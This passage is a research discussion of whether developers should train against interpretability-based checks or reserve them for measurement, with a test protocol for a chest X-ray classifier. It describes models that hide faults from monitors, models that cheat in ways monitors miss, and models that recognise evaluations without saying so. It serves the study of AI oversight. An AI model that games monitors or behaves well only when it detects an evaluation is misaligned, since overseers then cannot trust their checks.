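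Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. For instance, training on many texts that solve maths problems in pirate slang would teach the model both maths and the slang. Goodfire splits the model's activations into features with readable labels. For each feature, it multiplies the activation by the inner product of the feature's direction and the training gradient, then averages over the text. The result indicates how strongly the update would affect that feature, so the developer can keep the maths and discard the slang.

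Deleting the slang directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this by "not fighting backprop", meaning that they do not oppose what the model learns from the data. One objection is that a developer can select only among features that the tool has found and labelled correctly. If the slang still helps to predict the training text, the remaining error can cause unlabelled parts of the model to learn it. The linear model of Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, describes this kind of shift.

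Goodfire's stronger evidence comes from training a model to hallucinate less, with rewards from a probe that read a frozen copy of the model. The improvement lasted through billions of tokens of training, and the probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model. But a probe that still works after training is weak evidence that the training improved the model, as the lectures and refusals in Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiment showed.

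These methods may reach a leading developer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

### Reserving a check for measurement

A middle course is to train on some checks and keep others for measurement only. Goodfire suggests using tools that need little compute for training, because training runs them constantly. The final test can then use slower, more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire describes such solutions as hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively. It also notes that its most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be of one another.

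A reserved check is less useful if it tends to miss the same faulty models as the trained check. Suppose each check misses 10% of faulty models, and training removes every fault that the trained check detects, so the only faulty models left are those it misses. If the two checks err independently, the reserved check still catches 90% of these, but if their errors overlap heavily, it might catch only 20%. Tests on ordinary faulty models would not reveal this overlap, because the reserved check would still miss only 10% of them. Testers therefore need to measure the reserved check's miss rate on faulty models that have passed the trained check.

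*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses a related calculation for models that pursue hidden goals. It assumes that training removes the models a monitor can catch and leaves the relative proportions of the rest unchanged. Suppose 70% of possible models are sound, 27% have a visible fault and 3% have an invisible one. Training raises the share of sound models to 96% and the share with an invisible fault to 4.1%. A developer who used the monitor only to reject models, and abandoned the project after a rejection, would release a model with an invisible fault 3% of the time. On these assumptions, the essay concludes that developers should almost never train against such a monitor.

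The essay then considers whether training might generalise to invisible faults. In this example, training would reduce these faults overall if it repaired more than 27% of them. For shortcuts, though, the starting assumption is too optimistic, because training favours models that use a shortcut invisibly over models that do not use it.

Reserved checks also become less reliable with use, because every change a developer makes in response to a result lets the check influence the next model. Mowshowitz gives an example from OpenAI, which fixed flaws in its training tasks after a monitor exposed cheating. OpenAI acknowledged that this could slightly favour kinds of cheating the monitor cannot find, though it had not observed the effect.

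How quickly a check becomes unreliable with repeated use depends partly on how much each result reveals. Three pass/fail results have only 8 possible sequences, so the feedback can lead to at most 8 different final models. Three scores reported as whole percentages have about a million, so a developer can fit the final model much more closely to the quirks of the test images. The tester should therefore report only a pass or a fail, log every use and replace the images regularly. Once developers have found a way around the method itself, the tester needs a different method, because new images no longer help.

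Developers can also compromise a reserved check by accidentally training against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can easily put training pressure on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them. OpenAI accidentally let some of its graders see the chain of thought during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, however, considers OpenAI's follow-up moderately strong evidence that monitoring did not become much worse. A measure of how well monitors could use the chain of thought stayed fairly constant, which rules out a very large effect but not a smaller one. Both cases concern written reasoning, so they don't show how the same accident would affect an attribution map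 or a probe.

A reserved check should differ from the trained one in both what it reads and how it calculates. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that looks very unlike a probe. One language model turns an activation into a written description, another turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the team used the tool to find cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not write this down. They corroborated the findings with independent methods.

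The tester does not have to choose a concept in advance, which is an advantage over probes. But the tool reads activations, so it could miss a concept that training has moved to another layer, just as a probe at the original layer would. Fel and colleagues caution that descriptions written by a separate model may reflect what that model has learned instead of what the model under test represents. Erasing a drain and rerunning a classifier avoids both problems because this test uses only the classifier's output.

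Nobody yet knows how far to trust such checks on language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Developers may still come to depend more on internal checks, because models' written reasoning may come to reveal less. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read a model's activations directly has become more urgent.

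Doubts about how well these monitors work do not settle whether to train on them. If a monitor makes many errors, less is lost when training spoils it, but there are also more ways for training to satisfy it without changing the behaviour.

### Testing a model trained or selected on attributions

A tester can combine five tests for a model with a known shortcut. The table shows how they apply to a pneumothorax classifier whose training penalised attribution on chest drains.

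| Test | What the tester does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Broken shortcut | Measures accuracy on every combination of disease and drain | Whether the model uses another shortcut that is still intact in the test images |
| Changed feature | Erases or adds the whole drain in an X-ray and records the change in output | Whether the model responds to real differences as it does to edited ones |
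| Unguided attribution | Recomputes the maps with a method that differs in kind from the one used in training | Whether the methods share a blind spot, or the model uses a shortcut inside the mask |
| Random masks | Repeats the training with masks that mark the wrong regions | Whether the final model still uses the drain, even if the correct masks improved it |
| Refitted probe | Fits new linear and nonlinear detectors of the drain to the trained model | Whether the output depends on the drain, if a probe finds it; whether the drain survives elsewhere, if none does |

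The first two tests measure behaviour and should decide whether the model is acceptable. The other three help to explain the result. A model that fails on untreated patients is unacceptable even if its map is good. A poor map does not prove that a model depends on the drain, as Viviano and colleagues' task with drawn crosses showed.

The tester needs two separate sets of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the diagnosis, one for choosing the strength of the penalty and one for a single final measurement. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 246 patients in each of the four groups. Untreated collapses may also be harder to see, so a low score in that group could reflect difficult images rather than reliance on the shortcut. A reference model trained on balanced groups would help to distinguish the two explanations. A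 developer with enough images to train that model may do better to use balanced groups from the start and skip the attribution penalty.

Editing the drain requires a control for the edit itself. The tester can erase a strip of the same size and shape elsewhere in the X-ray and compare the two changes in output. The tester also needs to look at individual patients as well as the average. If erasing the drain raises the score by 0.2 for half of the patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, the average change is zero even though the drain affects every prediction.

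A clean unguided map is evidence that the model ignores the drain only if the method would have shown the drain had the model used it. To check this, the tester runs the method on an ordinary classifier that tests with edited images have shown to rely on drains. The tester can then roughly estimate the smallest reliance the method can detect by training more classifiers on data with progressively weaker correlations between drain and disease.

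Swapping masks between patients produces wrong masks with realistic sizes and shapes. But lungs appear in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a swapped mask may still cover much of the correct region, and the control would then understate the value of accurate masks. Adding a control with masks over clearly irrelevant regions avoids this problem, and a training run without masks shows whether wrong masks harm the model. If developers used attributions only to select among finished models, there is no mask training to repeat, so the tester can instead compare the selected model with the average candidate on images where the shortcut no longer works.

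To refit the probe, the tester trains it on some patients and tests it on others, then repeats this with shuffled drain labels to confirm that its score falls to chance. It is not a failure if the probe detects the drain and the edits show that the drain has no effect on the output, but the tester should then repeat the behavioural tests after any further training.

For all five tests, the tester must be able to name the feature, and for the behavioural ones, the tester must also be able to change it. This is easy with sycophancy, because a tester can ask the same question with and without an objection from the user. It is much harder to test whether a language model behaves well only because it detects an evaluation, since the tester would have to remove every sign of the evaluation and could not be sure of finding them all. Mowshowitz's premise that no other test would expose the behaviour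 is most plausible for this kind of behaviour, and so is the case for keeping internal checks out of training.
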